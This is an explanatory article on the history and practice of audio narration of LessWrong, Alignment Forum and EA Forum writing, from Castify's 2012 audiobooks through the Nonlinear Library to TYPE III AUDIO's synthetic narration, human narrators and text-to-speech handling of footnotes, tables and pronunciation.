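# Audio narration of AI safety forum posts, papers and books

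## The forums, the projects and how narration grew from 2012 to 2026

Much of the writing on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, first appears on a few internet forums. Since 2012, a series of small projects has turned part of it into audio narration, in which a voice reads a finished text aloud, unlike the conversation on an interview podcast. The reader may be a hired narrator, a volunteer or the author (human narration), or software (synthetic narration, which most of the projects call AI narration). People listen while they commute, exercise or do chores, and some listen because they find reading from a screen difficult.

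### Forums, karma, feeds and synthetic voices

LessWrong is a discussion site about human reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, founded it in 2009. His essays, which the site groups into series called sequences, were its original core. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its posts cover AI risk, global health, animal welfare and many other topics.

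Readers on all three sites vote posts up or down, and the resulting score is the post's karma. A vote from a member of high standing counts for more than a newcomer's. Staff also pick some posts for wider attention, and these are called "curated". (LessWrong had a similar category in 2012, called "promoted" posts.) Narration projects use both karma and curation to choose posts, because the forums publish far more than anyone would want to hear. Each project sets its own karma threshold.

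Listeners usually get the audio through a podcast feed, a machine-readable list of episodes. Once a listener adds the feed's address to a podcast app, the app downloads new recordings automatically and remembers where the listener stopped. Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio without a human reader. Some LessWrong members were already using it in 2012, but the first company to sell them recordings used human readers.

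### Castify, 2012

On 3 December 2012, *LessWrong podcasts* (Louie, 2012) announced a partnership with Castify, a new company that had professional readers record blog posts and sold the recordings as podcasts. Castify began with a whole sequence by Yudkowsky, "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", for $4.99. The release was a test of demand, and Louie asked readers which sequences they wanted next and whether they would follow a regular channel of promoted posts.

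About half of the announcement's 99 comments belong to one argument, which began with a misspelt "they're" in the post and turned to whether LessWrong's members spend too much effort on looking clever. The rest are a fairly useful record of what early customers cared about, starting with the terms of sale. Castify called the purchase a subscription and gave buyers six months to download files they could keep forever. Kaj_Sotala, a regular on the site, asked why this was called a subscription, and pointed out that people buy more freely from shops that let them download again after a hard drive crash. A Castify founder found this "pretty convincing". The company extended the limit to one year, then dropped it and sold each sequence outright. Endovior, who had been put off by the payment model, bought a sequence.

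Reactions to the voice were warm. DaFranker praised the reader, whose name was George, but wanted longer pauses between points because Yudkowsky's essays are dense. Curiouskid doubted that technical material would work at all and suggested leaving out the sequence on quantum physics. Jabberslythe already preferred a synthetic voice to almost any human narrator and got through two or three books a day that way, which EricHerboso found hard to believe. Richard_Kennaway took a position between them, saying that a narrator should not distract from the text and should be, in effect, better text-to-speech. Castify replied that it would use only human readers.

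A week later Castify added three more sequences. It also sold "The Simple Truth", Yudkowsky's long parable about what it means for a belief to be true, separately for 99 cents, for anyone unwilling to spend five dollars on a trial. Endovior bought that too, listened for about 45 minutes, moved on to the "Map and Territory" sequence, and found a small disclaimer saying it included the essay. Endovior bought the sequence anyway, and Castify offered a refund on the essay. Castify also had to look into why iTunes was loading the episodes in a haphazard order. Another customer wrote "Great voice actor!" and bought everything.

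The more serious objection was to charging at all. One commenter asked how much Castify would want for releasing an episode under a free licence, and Castify replied that it could not afford to produce recordings for free. The commenter then asked for a total price, arguing that LessWrong wanted its ideas to reach people who had never heard of the site and would never pay to hear them. The commenter suggested that LessWrong readers could raise the sum in advance so that Castify could give copies away. Castify did release the 99-cent essay under a free licence as an experiment.

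Castify auditioned members of the community as readers, but Rick_from_Castify later turned down a volunteer, explaining that a professional voice actor "makes a big difference on the listening experience". The company added "A Human's Guide to Words" to its catalogue, then the long sequence on reductionism. It released the seventh sequence, on metaethics, along with the product that most resembles today's feeds, a paid subscription to new promoted posts. Castify announced both in *The Promoted Posts and the Metaethics sequence now available in audio* and aimed to have new posts read and delivered within 48 hours. The subscription could include only posts whose authors had agreed to a suitable licence.

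Castify next took on the sequences as a book. In *Kickstarting the audio version of the upcoming book "The Sequences"*, Rick_from_Castify expected more than 35 hours of audio and asked for the money up front through Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, so that the company would not carry a large production cost without revenue to offset it. The critic of the paywall had proposed something similar, but in that proposal backers would pay to make the audio free, whereas Castify's backers were pre-ordering a product.

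Castify finished the audiobook, but the service did not last. When it scrapped the download limit, it had promised to keep purchases available for at least two years. About five years after the launch, a reader asked on Louie's post whether the sequences were still available anywhere as audio, since Castify seemed to be gone. The friendly comments of 2012 came from people who already read the site every day, so they are weak evidence that a wider paying audience existed.

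### Volunteers and the Nonlinear Library, 2021

Garrett Baker and David Reinstein started the EA Forum's first narration podcast in July 2021. It was free and run entirely by volunteers, and *The EA Forum Podcast is up and running* asked for more people to narrate, edit and organise. A shortage of volunteer time seems to have been its main weakness. The volunteers published their last narration of a post in January 2022 and used the feed for spoken weekly summaries from that September, according to *Announcing*, a later post by the EA Forum Team about the forum's official podcast.

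On 19 October 2021 Kat Woods announced the Nonlinear Library, an automated competitor to the volunteer-run projects. It was made by Nonlinear, an organisation concerned with risks to humanity's survival and with extreme suffering. Its software took each day's most upvoted posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, converted them to speech and published them in a podcast feed. Nonlinear had considered human readers but rejected them because they would cost at least $30 an episode, against about $1 for text-to-speech. It also estimated that human readers might manage seven articles a week, far too few to keep up with new posts or cover the archive.

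Nonlinear argued for the project on the grounds that research usually changes nothing if nobody reads it, and that only a small share of the community reads even the top posts. It reasoned that raising the readership of the whole EA Forum by 1% could well do more than a researcher promoting their own work, which might raise a small readership by half. The wider increase would also bring more readers to the few exceptionally important posts that nobody can identify in advance.

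Nonlinear's arithmetic is fine, but its argument depends on whether the listening is extra, because someone who hears a post they would otherwise have read adds nothing to the total. Nonlinear described the figures in its illustration as purely hypothetical. One commenter, who wrote posts and wanted to know how much traction each of them got, asked Nonlinear to publish any listening statistics it had.

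In April 2022 Nonlinear added a separate feed for each forum, and playlists of roughly 400 of each forum's most upvoted posts of all time. A commenter noticed that sorting by votes had put a list of recommended textbooks and the preface to a book in LessWrong's top four. Under Nonlinear's launch post on the EA Forum, one listener had found the library "super useful" for months, while another wondered whether they were alone in finding the voice really unpleasant. In *Two Podcast Opportunities*, finm (2021) welcomed both the library and the volunteer podcast but wrote that "genuine spoken word still beats TTS".

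### The forums get official audio, 2022–2023

Two podcasts with human narrators were announced in 2022, the LessWrong Curated Podcast on 22 June and Radio Bostrom on 9 August, according to LessWrong's *Audio* page. The first carried readings of posts curated by LessWrong's staff. The second carried readings of academic papers by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a general audience. Peter Hartree, Perrin Walker and Katy Moore made Radio Bostrom, which TYPE III AUDIO's *About us* calls a "pilot" for the company. Hartree founded TYPE III AUDIO later that year, and it has since become the main producer of narration in the field. Its core team was Hartree, two software engineers and Walker, the senior narrator, who posts on LessWrong as Solenoid_Entity.

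The EA Forum's staff soon worked with TYPE III AUDIO on an official podcast with human readers. In a comment on *Announcing EA Forum Podcast*, a co-founder of the volunteer podcast conceded that the volunteers' sound and narration were generally a bit worse, and offered to more or less close the old feed and point its listeners to the new one.

Synthetic narration followed within months. peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) introduced it on the EA Forum in *Announcement* on 30 May 2023 as a pilot. For a few weeks, every new post would have a player on its page, and the higher-scoring ones would also go out by podcast. They described the system as "Nonlinear Library 2.0" and thanked Woods's team for advice. The improvements included spoken cues for headings and lists, and a link to the original post in each episode's description. The link was the most common request Nonlinear had received,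 but for technical reasons Nonlinear had managed it on only some of its channels.

LessWrong began the same experiment on 20 July, after the EA Forum had made the feature permanent. In the comments under TYPE III AUDIO's *Announcement* on LessWrong, a reader with declining and uncorrectable eyesight said they had run into many of the faults of ordinary text-to-speech that the new system was meant to fix. Another reader liked how it handled headings but still found the voice robotic. Walker kept narrating most curated posts for the time being.

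### The end of the Nonlinear Library, 2024

For more than a year, the two forums had both an official synthetic narration and an unofficial one. Then, on 26 September 2024, the Nonlinear Library published a one-minute final episode. It said it had put out thousands of episodes, but the forums now had their own audio channels, so new episodes would have no "counterfactual impact", an effective altruist term for the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. It told listeners to search for the official feeds and subscribe.

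Closing a podcast because somebody else is doing the job is unusual, but it is consistent with Nonlinear's argument at launch, which was also about additional readers. The reasoning applies less well to the Alignment Forum. At launch, Nonlinear converted posts from that forum whatever their score, because there were so few of them. The official LessWrong feeds include Alignment Forum posts only if they earn enough karma or a curator chooses them. A technical post with few votes could still have a player on its own page, but it no longer appeared in podcast apps.

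### TYPE III AUDIO's feeds in 2026

TYPE III AUDIO now sells narration well beyond the forums. A publisher adds the company's player to its website, and the company narrates new writing and updates the podcast feed automatically. On 30 August 2026 TYPE III AUDIO listed these twelve feeds on its own site, as a selection of its work:

| Feed | What it carries | Newest episode shown |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong: Curated and Popular | Forum posts | 26 August 2026 |
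| EA Forum: Curated & Popular | Forum posts | None shown |
| Redwood Research | Posts from an AI safety research group | 27 August 2026 |
| Sentinel Minutes | A weekly round-up of global risks | 24 August 2026 |
| ChinAI Newsletter | Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on AI in China | 24 August 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours Career Guide | Chapters of a guide to choosing a career | 22 May 2026 |
| An Introduction to Utilitarianism | An online textbook of moral philosophy | 28 March 2026 |
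| AI Safety Fundamentals | Course readings | 16 January 2026 |
| Epoch AI Narrations | Work by a group that studies trends in AI | None shown |
| AI Frontiers | Articles on AI and its effects | None shown |
| CAIS AI Safety Newsletter | Newsletter of the Center for AI Safety | None shown |
| Radio Bostrom | Nick Bostrom's papers | None shown |

A feed with a blank in the last column may still be active. The podcast directory Play Podcasts counted 165 episodes from the EA Forum's curated feed in 2025 and 59 in the first months of 2026, with a median length of ten minutes.

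The feeds also overlap. On August 26 the LessWrong feed carried an investigation of how AI agents had behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Redwood Research's feed carried the same investigation the next day.

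## How a person narrates a post, and why forums stopped paying for it

TYPE III AUDIO now sells automatic narration, but it began with human readers. When it opened in October 2022, it planned to make 500 hours of human narration within a year, according to its *Review of Q4*. Within three months it had looked into synthetic voices, found them "quite good and improving rapidly", and added a target of at least 1,000 synthetic hours. It missed both targets, making 119 hours of human narration and about 500 of synthetic narration by the end of the year, according to its *Year 1 review*.

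### From the page to a finished recording

A forum's staff mostly choose which posts get narrated by curating them, but it may still be unclear what the narrator should read. Some posts are only a short summary with a link to a longer document. One listener asked the EA Forum's podcast to read the document in such cases, giving the report "AGI and lock-in" as an example, and Walker replied that this would be valuable in many cases. The co-founder of the older volunteer podcast wanted comment threads narrated too, because the co-founder thought the discussion was often worth more than the post. The new podcast's producers liked the idea. One of them had already suggested recording a couple of the replies to a post by Michael Nielsen but lost track of the suggestion, and nobody recorded them.

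The next step is to prepare the narration script, the version of the text that the narrator will read aloud, with links, symbols and footnotes cut or reworded. The narrator has to understand the piece at this stage, because even a term that a silent reader could skip has to be put into words. Walker, whose name on the EA Forum is SolenoidEntity, once got stuck on a footnote about computing power. A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations, and a day has roughly 10^5 seconds, so a machine running at one petaflop per second does about 10^20 operations in a day. People who measure AI training call that total a "petaflop/s-day". The footnote had defined the speed as if it were the daily total. Walker asked the author whether this was a typo, and how he would say the unit out loud. (Walker's suggested wording also contained a mistake, giving the speed as ten to the power of five.)

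Walker also queried a post on the chances of a war that kills everyone. The author argued that there was no obvious cap on deaths from advanced military AI, then wrote that there were "no strong reasons" to think wars could reach the scale of extinction. Walker asked if a "not" was missing. He also noticed a wrong sign in a table that the researcher TurnTrout had posted on LessWrong, and TurnTrout corrected it. When a person narrates an author's work, the author may therefore also get a free and unusually slow proofread, though usually after publication.

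Names and foreign words also take time. In *All of Solenoid_Entity's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his LessWrong comments, Walker says some websites are great but wrong often enough that he usually wants to check them against another source.

Recording doesn't need much equipment. TYPE III AUDIO's *How to record a great audio narration*, a five-minute guide for authors, covers what to buy, how to turn a bedroom into a studio and how to use Audacity, a free recording program. It warns that most beginners make basic mistakes "and their listeners suffer".

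Images and graphs are harder, because the narrator has to work out what a picture contributes to the argument and put that into a sentence or two. The company's early software did not attempt this. When it reached a table, it inserted a spoken remark such as "There's a table here, see the original post", the example given in TYPE III AUDIO's *AI narration*. Walker's readings include a 12-minute essay by the blogger dynomight, "Using axis lines for good or evil", which is about how to draw graphs and must have been hard to convey in audio.

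An audio engineer then edits the recording, and someone other than the narrator listens for mistakes. TYPE III AUDIO calls this proof-listening and had two people doing it in its first year. The Radio Bostrom project also used volunteers. Its launch announcement, *Radio Bostrom*, invited listeners to join an advisory group that would hear new narrations early and report problems. A new podcast also needs a feed, cover art and a submission to each directory. The EA Forum podcast was still missing from Google's directory a week after submission, and its producer was planning to find a Google employee to talk to.

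TYPE III AUDIO cites an industry standard of three to six hours of narration and editing for each hour of finished audio. In the last quarter of 2022, its team released 52 narrations totalling 31.5 hours, which at that ratio would have taken about 95 to 190 hours of work. The company paid its non-developer staff $30 to $50 an hour, so an average 36-minute episode would have cost about $55 to $180 to read and edit, excluding proof-listening. This estimate is rough because the ratio is a rule of thumb, not the company's own measurement, and dense posts full of formulas probably take longer. Synthetic speech then cost about a dollar per hour of audio, far less than even the low estimate for human narration.

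### Perrin Walker and his listeners

Walker came to LessWrong from the podcast of Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that was one of the most widely read among LessWrong's members. Alexander now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. A reader called Jeremiah began recording Alexander's posts in 2017. Walker edited the podcast for years and took over as narrator and publisher in 2020.

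Some reviewers criticized the new narrator. One, who listened through Bluetooth speakers while running, found the voice "indistinct" and couldn't make out the words. Another thought Walker spoke less cleanly than Jeremiah and that the recordings echoed, but was deeply grateful that somebody was making them. Jeremiah had also had critics, including one who asked for a "less sing song" delivery.

In June 2022 two people suggested a LessWrong podcast to a member of the site's staff over dinner. The staff member wrote to Walker and about a week later announced the LessWrong Curated Podcast with five episodes ready. Many of the first commenters already knew Walker's work. One said they had finished posts like Alexander's long piece on "biological anchors", a method of forecasting when AI will match human abilities, only because of the Slate Star Codex podcast. Another found listening much easier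 than reading and expected to get through far more of the curated posts. Some had been using text-to-speech and were glad to hear a person instead. One reader on the EA Forum could listen for eight hours a day but lost focus on a page in under an hour. They had tried a text-to-speech site and thought it was nowhere near as good as Walker's narration.

Walker soon took on much more narration, including about half of the Radio Bostrom papers, essays for the forecasting site Metaculus, most of the core readings for two AI safety courses, and a report on power-seeking AI that ran to more than three hours. He wrote in *Things Solenoid Narrates* (2024), under the name Solenoid, that people who loved one of these podcasts often didn't know the others existed. He partly blamed himself, because he finds self-promotion "cringey" and likes narration partly for being "in the background". He also said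 he keeps a folder of screenshots of every nice thing anyone has said about his reading.

### The switch to software in July 2023

According to one listener, LessWrong's curated podcast had switched to text-to-speech and "dramatically declined in quality" by 28 July 2023, eight days into the site's synthetic narration pilot. The listener found the new voice far too flawed to listen to, missed the effort Walker had put into describing images, and asked LessWrong to reverse the change or move the synthetic narrations to a separate podcast.

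A second listener gave up partway through "Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think" and said they would rather read an article than hear a machine read it. A third, Timeroutes, had relied on the podcast as their only regular contact with LessWrong. Timeroutes found that the synthetic voice's unnatural emphasis made the essays confusing, and so skipped every episode it read. After some months with only synthetic episodes, Timeroutes activated a LessWrong account just to ask what was going on.

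These are only a few people, and listeners who don't mind a change rarely write in. Timeroutes also conceded that a synthetic podcast was better than none. But the complaint about emphasis is serious. Stress on the wrong word is worse than a mispronounced name because it can obscure the contrast an author is drawing between two claims, and a listener who is out walking can't easily go back to check.

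The LessWrong team agreed that human and synthetic readings belonged in separate podcasts. It also said that it was "a bit more funding crunched now" and that a custom human reading was less obviously worth the money for every curated post. Software was cheaper and could easily cover a large part of the site. The team treated paying for human readings and using software as separate decisions, which seems right, because cheap narration for hundreds of posts is worth having whether or not anybody also pays Walker to read the best thirty. The shortage of money therefore counted against the human readings more than the arrival of software did.

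The EA Forum's staff said that software could narrate every post on the forum for the price of a few professional human readings a week. They added that most engagement with a post comes in its first few days, and certainly within the first week, so it was tricky to get a human recording out in time. They also expected synthetic voices to keep improving, and already preferred TYPE III AUDIO's to the Nonlinear Library's, largely because TYPE III AUDIO used newer speech software. These considerations made it harder to justify continuing to pay human narrators.

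A commenter who wanted to keep some human readings disputed several of these points. They argued that synthetic narration would soon cost almost nothing, so the forum could have both. The forum didn't need professional readers, because people were willing to record posts for free and often did a decent job. Most posts are not urgent, and the commenter would rather the forum encouraged people to return to old questions than to rush out a reply. They added that people can get a lot out of listening without leaving a comment. The commenter conceded that if paying readers meant much less synthetic narration, the forum had chosen correctly.

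The timing argument looks weaker than the price argument. Votes and comments cluster in a post's first days, but podcast listeners are often catching up, and TYPE III AUDIO expected its first year's narrations to be played slightly more in the following year than they had been already. (Most of that audience was for a career guide, which goes out of date more slowly than a forum post.) Free labour also has a poor record, because the EA Forum's volunteer podcast had stopped publishing readings of posts after about six months.

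By autumn 2023 TYPE III AUDIO had made human recordings of about 30 curated posts for each forum. It announced that it would wind down its human narration service in the last quarter of 2024 and that Walker would carry on independently.

### Authors who read their own work

The EA Forum's staff still let authors replace the synthetic narration of a post with their own recording. Several writers on AI risk were already reading their own work aloud. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, started recording his blog in July 2021 as *Cold Takes Audio*. Cold Takes (2021) opened with essays from his "Most Important Century" series, which argues that AI could make this century the most important in history. He advertised the recordings as "Amateur read-throughs" for people who prefer listening. The newest episode in the feed dates from February 2023.

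Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, has kept going for longer. *Joe Carlsmith Audio* (Carlsmith, 2022) had reached 71 episodes by March 2026. The October 2022 episodes credit TYPE III AUDIO with editing his recordings, a service the company sold to authors as "You record, we edit". One reviewer, who thought Carlsmith was wrong about the foundations of ethics but "great in all other ways", called the narration top shelf.

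The volunteer podcast's co-founder wanted more authors to narrate their own posts, because an author's voice conveys tone and intention that another reader has to guess at. Peter Hartree agreed, but only if the author had a strong natural talent for narration, was motivated to do it, and had no better use for the time. He worried slightly that some authors would love the idea too much to notice that they had better things to do, but added that he was probably overthinking it. In practice, his team would do a quick check and help anyone who was keen, unless something was obviously wrong.

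The second condition matters more for long essays. Carlsmith's "On green" lasts 75 minutes, which means roughly four to seven and a half hours of work at the industry ratio. An editor can do a good part of that work, but the author still has to read the whole essay aloud and redo any mistakes. Authors do have the advantage of already knowing how to pronounce "petaflop/s-day" and whether a "not" is missing.

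### Readings that listeners paid for

Walker's curated readings resumed with funding from listeners. By February 2024 the podcast was releasing episodes marked "[HUMAN VOICE]", with an appeal for support through Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a regular sum. Of the 20 episodes that LessWrong released between 20 February and 12 April, Walker read twelve, software read seven, and Carlsmith supplied his own recording of "On green". They all went out on the same feed, despite what the team had said the previous summer, but listeners could use the label to decide which ones to skip.

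Walker's twelve readings total about four hours and twenty minutes of audio. At the usual ratio they would have taken 13 to 26 hours of work, which one person could manage over seven weeks. The dates also support what the EA Forum's staff had said about timing. Each of the seven synthetic episodes appeared within about a week of the post, one on the same day. Most of Walker's came out in batches, including four on 5 April and three a week later.

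### Walker's forecast

In his 2024 list, Walker wrote that synthetic narration was already sharply reducing the value of his own work. He expected "non-celebrity" human narration to be "essentially redundant within 1-2 years", or by 2026 at the latest. He thought clients would still pay someone like the actor Stephen Fry, and authors would still read their own writing, which audiences like very much. He said he would probably fall back on the Astral Codex Ten and LessWrong podcasts for as long as the Patreon income justified the time. He thought the change was probably a good thing.

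On the forums, he has turned out to be about right. TYPE III AUDIO's software read all eleven episodes that appeared on a LessWrong feed between 16 and 22 November 2026. *Narration podcasts for newsletters by Redwood Epoch Zvi*, a 2026 post by the producer of LessWrong's narration podcasts, lists their other feeds and mentions human narrators only for Radio Bostrom.

The exceptions are harder to check. Carlsmith's feed released an 82-minute essay on restraining AI development in March 2026, but the episode list does not name a reader. Astral Codex Ten was still releasing audio in October 2026, including four episodes on one day, and in January of that year it described its podcast as "just me reading Scott Alexander's blog posts". That description may be old. The directory entry for Jeremiah Prophet's *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* (2017) still named him as publisher in 2026, six years after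 he handed the podcast to Walker. The entry listed 42 episodes in roughly the first half of 2026, well below the pace of 2021, when the podcast released 192.

The forums stopped paying for most human readings in 2023, before software was good enough to replace a human reader. "Redundant" also suggests that it already was, but regular listeners could hear the difference, and some left because of it. Synthetic voices were improving quickly elsewhere. One EA Forum listener, who complained that the forum's voice had fallen behind the technology, had listened to an audiobook for about 15 minutes before a glitch revealed that no person was reading it.

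## How software turns a web page into speech

Producing the sound is the easy part of synthetic narration. Charles He, who had built a text-to-speech app for personal use, said in a comment on Nonlinear's launch post that generating the voice took two lines of code. Another commenter, eca, already had an app with good voices, but it read out junk from the page along with the article, which eca considered the real bottleneck. Before generating speech, a program has to find the text, decide which parts a listener needs, announce things that only a reader can see, and decide how to read out a word like "ePPP".

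The July 2023 post that announced synthetic narration on LessWrong is a useful example of these steps. TYPE III AUDIO's software narrated the post, and one reader reported the narration's mistakes with timestamps.

### Finding the text

According to TYPE III AUDIO's *Audio embed player*, a guide for website owners, the company's player looks up a page's address in a database when the page loads. If the database has a narration for that address, the player loads it. Otherwise, the system makes one without the author having to submit anything.

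The software must then separate the article from the menus, adverts and sign-up boxes around it. The Nonlinear Library sometimes missed the article, and a listener found 22-second episodes that contained only the spoken introduction and sign-off. Software can also read too much of the page. Under the rules in TYPE III AUDIO's *Narration markup*, a website owner can tag any part of a page to keep it out of the audio, such as an invitation to subscribe to a newsletter.

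A recording also preserves the text from the day the software fetched it. At 1:19 in the narration of the LessWrong announcement, listeners heard that Walker would keep reading "selected" curated posts, but the word on the page was "most". The reader who noticed this assumed that somebody had edited the post afterwards, and pointed out that an author might even add a line admitting that everything in an essay is wrong, while people went on listening to the old version. Editing a post doesn't change its address, so a player that checks only the address will keep finding the old recording. TYPE III AUDIO could redo a narration on request, and was working on detecting significant changes and redoing the audio automatically. That would help people who listen on the page, but a podcast app may already have downloaded the old file.

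### Slashes, footnotes and appendices

The next step serves the same purpose as Walker's narration script. The software drops long web addresses and academic citations, then rewrites anything that would sound wrong if read aloud exactly as written.

Much of what is known about errors at this stage comes from TYPE III AUDIO's comparison of its own software with the Nonlinear Library's. The company chose the posts and was advertising its product, so the comparison can't show how often either system failed. But the individual mistakes are specific enough to be believable, and anyone could play the recordings.

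One of the posts, which gave advice on communicating with people in biosecurity policy, contained many slashes. Nonlinear's software skipped them, so listeners heard "DURC/ePPP research" as "DURC ePPP research", as if this were a single thing. (DURC is research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm, and an ePPP is a germ that researchers have made more likely to cause a pandemic.) TYPE III AUDIO's software replaced the slash with "or".

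Software can usually read a slash as "or", but a slash can mean other things. Nonlinear's software read "2/3rds" in a review of the problem of landmines as "two three R D S". In the unit "petaflop/s-day", the slash means "per". A program that always replaced the slash with "or" would get both wrong, so software has to check the characters on either side first.

Footnotes are harder because there is no good place to put them. Reading a footnote where its number appears interrupts the sentence, but by the end the listener has forgotten what it refers to. Nonlinear's software read footnotes at the end without announcing them, so at 10:50 in the biosecurity post the author's conclusion ran into a series of disconnected remarks. TYPE III AUDIO called this confusing. It considered most of that post's footnotes important for understanding the piece, but thought one that only gave a reference should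 be mentioned rather than read out.

By 2026 the company's software was leaving out many footnotes. The episode notes in LessWrong's curated feed that May listed nine omitted footnotes for a post about a congressional campaign and seven for an essay on the personalities of AI models. Listeners probably missed very little from some of these omissions. But in April, LessWrong's larger feed carried an essay in which Kaj_Sotala argued that every "social idea" acquires a corrupted version. The narration omitted all four of the essay's footnotes, including one on the term "social idea". Nonlinear's listeners would at least have heard that note, even if they couldn't tell what it referred to.

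By default, TYPE III AUDIO's software announces appendices, collapsed boxes and long examples but doesn't read their contents. Website owners can add a tag that makes the software read any of these in full, or ask the company to change the default for their site. The rule about appendices is either recent or doesn't apply everywhere, because a May 2026 episode about players of the board game Go listed two appendices in its outline, and the first ran for just over a minute.

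### Announcing what the ear can't see

On a web page, headings are larger than the surrounding text and long quotations are usually indented, but Nonlinear's early narrations didn't signal either. One commenter suggested longer pauses around headings and perhaps a different voice for quotations. A different voice would fix the more serious problem, because authors often quote someone in order to disagree, and listeners who hear only one voice can mistake the quotation for the author's own opinion.

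TYPE III AUDIO used audio notes to tell listeners about formatting such as lists. The narration of the LessWrong announcement had two misplaced notes in its first minute. At 0:44 listeners heard "That's the end of that list" when there had been no list. The reader who reported it suspected that the software treated any colon as a sign that bullet points would follow. Eight seconds later, a note announced a real list, but it came before the sub-heading "Podcast feeds" instead of after it. TYPE III AUDIO replied that its rules for lists were fairly complex because it wanted to keep helpful notes without repeating them too often. A post with ten short lists could otherwise contain twenty announcements.

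Computer code also caused repetition. A post about the inner workings of GPT-2, an early language model, contained several blocks of code, and the software replaced each one with the same spoken placeholder. The company promised to fix this the following week. It added that code is usually unsuitable for narration, but that the software should ideally have read the code in this post. At the time, the company had no method for determining what a piece of code contributes to an argument, which the software would need in order to decide when to read it.

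The company's original rule was to announce a table and move on. The announcement now includes the table's caption or column headings, so the listener at least learns what the table is about. If the website owner asks for a full reading, the software reads the table row by row, giving the column name before each value. Listeners can follow a table this way, but it is slow, because even ten rows and five columns make fifty values, each with its label. The company will read out tables of up to about 3,000 words, or roughly 20 minutes of audio, and uses a short announcement for longer ones.

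Mathematics is even harder to turn into speech. Authors on LessWrong write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a fraction is the command "frac" followed by two sets of curly brackets. TYPE III AUDIO said at the launch that its software would handle this notation gracefully in all cases and read it aloud in some simple ones. In practice, a post full of formulas gets a warning. When LessWrong's feed carried a mathematical post by David Lorell in late 2025, the episode opened with a note that the article had 86 uses of LaTeX and might be difficult to follow, and directed listeners to a link to the original. In 2021, Kat Woods had considered adding a similar disclaimer to Nonlinear Library articles with a lot of numbers, or leaving those articles out.

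How well the software handles a picture depends on the text the author has supplied with it. This can include a caption, which everyone can see, and alt text, a hidden description for people who can't see the image. During the EA Forum pilot, the software read captions but skipped alt text. TYPE III AUDIO said it had written the code for alt text but forgotten to include it. By the LessWrong launch seven weeks later, the list of features included alt text.

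A website owner can also write an audio note and hide it from the page, so that only listeners get it. One of the company's examples is a sentence stating the trend in a chart. This is close to what Walker used to do for graphs, but someone has to write the note.

The images go into the episode notes, where many listeners will never see them. In its standard notes, TYPE III AUDIO warns that Apple Podcasts and Spotify do not show images there, and recommends trying the app Pocket Casts. The EA Forum's episodes had the same warning in October 2026. The image descriptions can also be cut off. In November 2026, several on LessWrong's feed stopped after the words "Bar graph titled", probably because the graph's title came next in quotation marks, and a quotation mark can end the description in a web page's code.

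### Pronunciation

By default, TYPE III AUDIO's software spells out acronyms letter by letter. This is right for "IED" (improvised explosive device) but wrong for "NATO", so the company keeps a growing database of exceptions, and the quality of the system depends largely on how complete that database is. Nonlinear's software seems to have guessed. It read "IED" in the landmine post as "E D", and it read "ePPP" as "ep", which TYPE III AUDIO conceded might be acceptable, depending on how people in the field talk.

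When the software narrated the LessWrong announcement, it mispronounced "LaTeX" immediately after a promise that it would handle specialist terminology gracefully. TYPE III AUDIO said that it could often fix such errors quickly once somebody reported them. A correction to the database also carries over to later narrations, whereas each new human reader has to learn the pronunciation. "LaTeX" was worth correcting because the software's standard warning about formulas contains the word.

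### Publishing

The system then sends the finished audio to the podcast feed with a title, a link to the original post and, for many episodes, an outline with each section's start time. Mistakes in these details don't affect the narration, but they can make an episode hard to find or navigate.

Some EA Forum members have an orange diamond emoji in their usernames. A listener commented under *Announcing EA Forum Podcast* that their podcast app couldn't handle emojis in filenames, and the producers removed them at the listener's request. In April 2026, the outlines on LessWrong's feed were missing apostrophes, so a section of one post became "Whats In A Name". This fault is mostly cosmetic, but TYPE III AUDIO's web player can put a play button beside a heading only if the heading exactly matches a chapter title in the audio, so a missing apostrophe in the chapter title would be enough to lose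 the button. The outlines had apostrophes again by June. In November, a 47-minute episode on the retirement of old AI models was released with no title, only a pair of empty quotation marks and the author's name.

### From Matthew to Ryan, and perhaps Ava

Charles He thought he recognised the Nonlinear Library's voice as "Matthew", from Amazon's speech service Polly, and Woods confirmed it. People later complained about the voice, but the first reactions were better. One commenter called it "virtually indistinguishable from a human". Another, RyanCarey, agreed that it was good but thought it lost some of the rhythm and stress of human speech.

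TYPE III AUDIO used a rival service, Microsoft Azure. When it launched the EA Forum pilot, it asked readers whether they would prefer a female or an American narrator. Readers suggested ideas such as letting each author choose a voice or picking one at random for each post. The company had already looked into random voices and was surprised to find that Azure's voices performed differently from one another, so each additional voice would need its own checks. The British female voices were "quite buggy" in quick tests. The company also guessed that people understand a familiar voice better and can play it faster, although it had only anecdotes to support this.

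In 2024, TYPE III AUDIO responded to a complaint that the EA Forum's voice had fallen behind the technology. It wrote that Azure was still the best option overall given its cost, speed, reliability and detailed controls, and that lifelike delivery was only one consideration. The company was surprised that nothing much better had appeared, but it expected a better option later that year and intended to switch when one arrived.

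In December, TYPE III AUDIO asked listeners to choose between its existing voice, Azure's "Ryan", and three new ones. It had shortlisted the new voices after reviewing about nine commercial speech services and a few free ones. It considered the three about equally good in emphasis and error rate, so the choice was mainly a matter of taste. *EA Forum audio* (2024) linked to samples and a voting form, open until 16 December, and a parallel post went up on LessWrong.

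In the poll, Ryan and a new voice called Echo tied for first, slightly ahead of the other two, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Listeners did have preferences, but these varied widely and more or less cancelled out. The company had seen the same thing with human narrators, who received "love letters" and "hate mail" in surprisingly similar proportions.

TYPE III AUDIO kept Ryan for two other reasons. Regular listeners were used to the voice, so a change would have a real cost for the people who listened most. There was also some evidence that expressive voices are harder to understand at high speed, and Ryan was the least expressive of the four. (A listener who cared mainly about playback at double speed or more had asked the company to look into this.)

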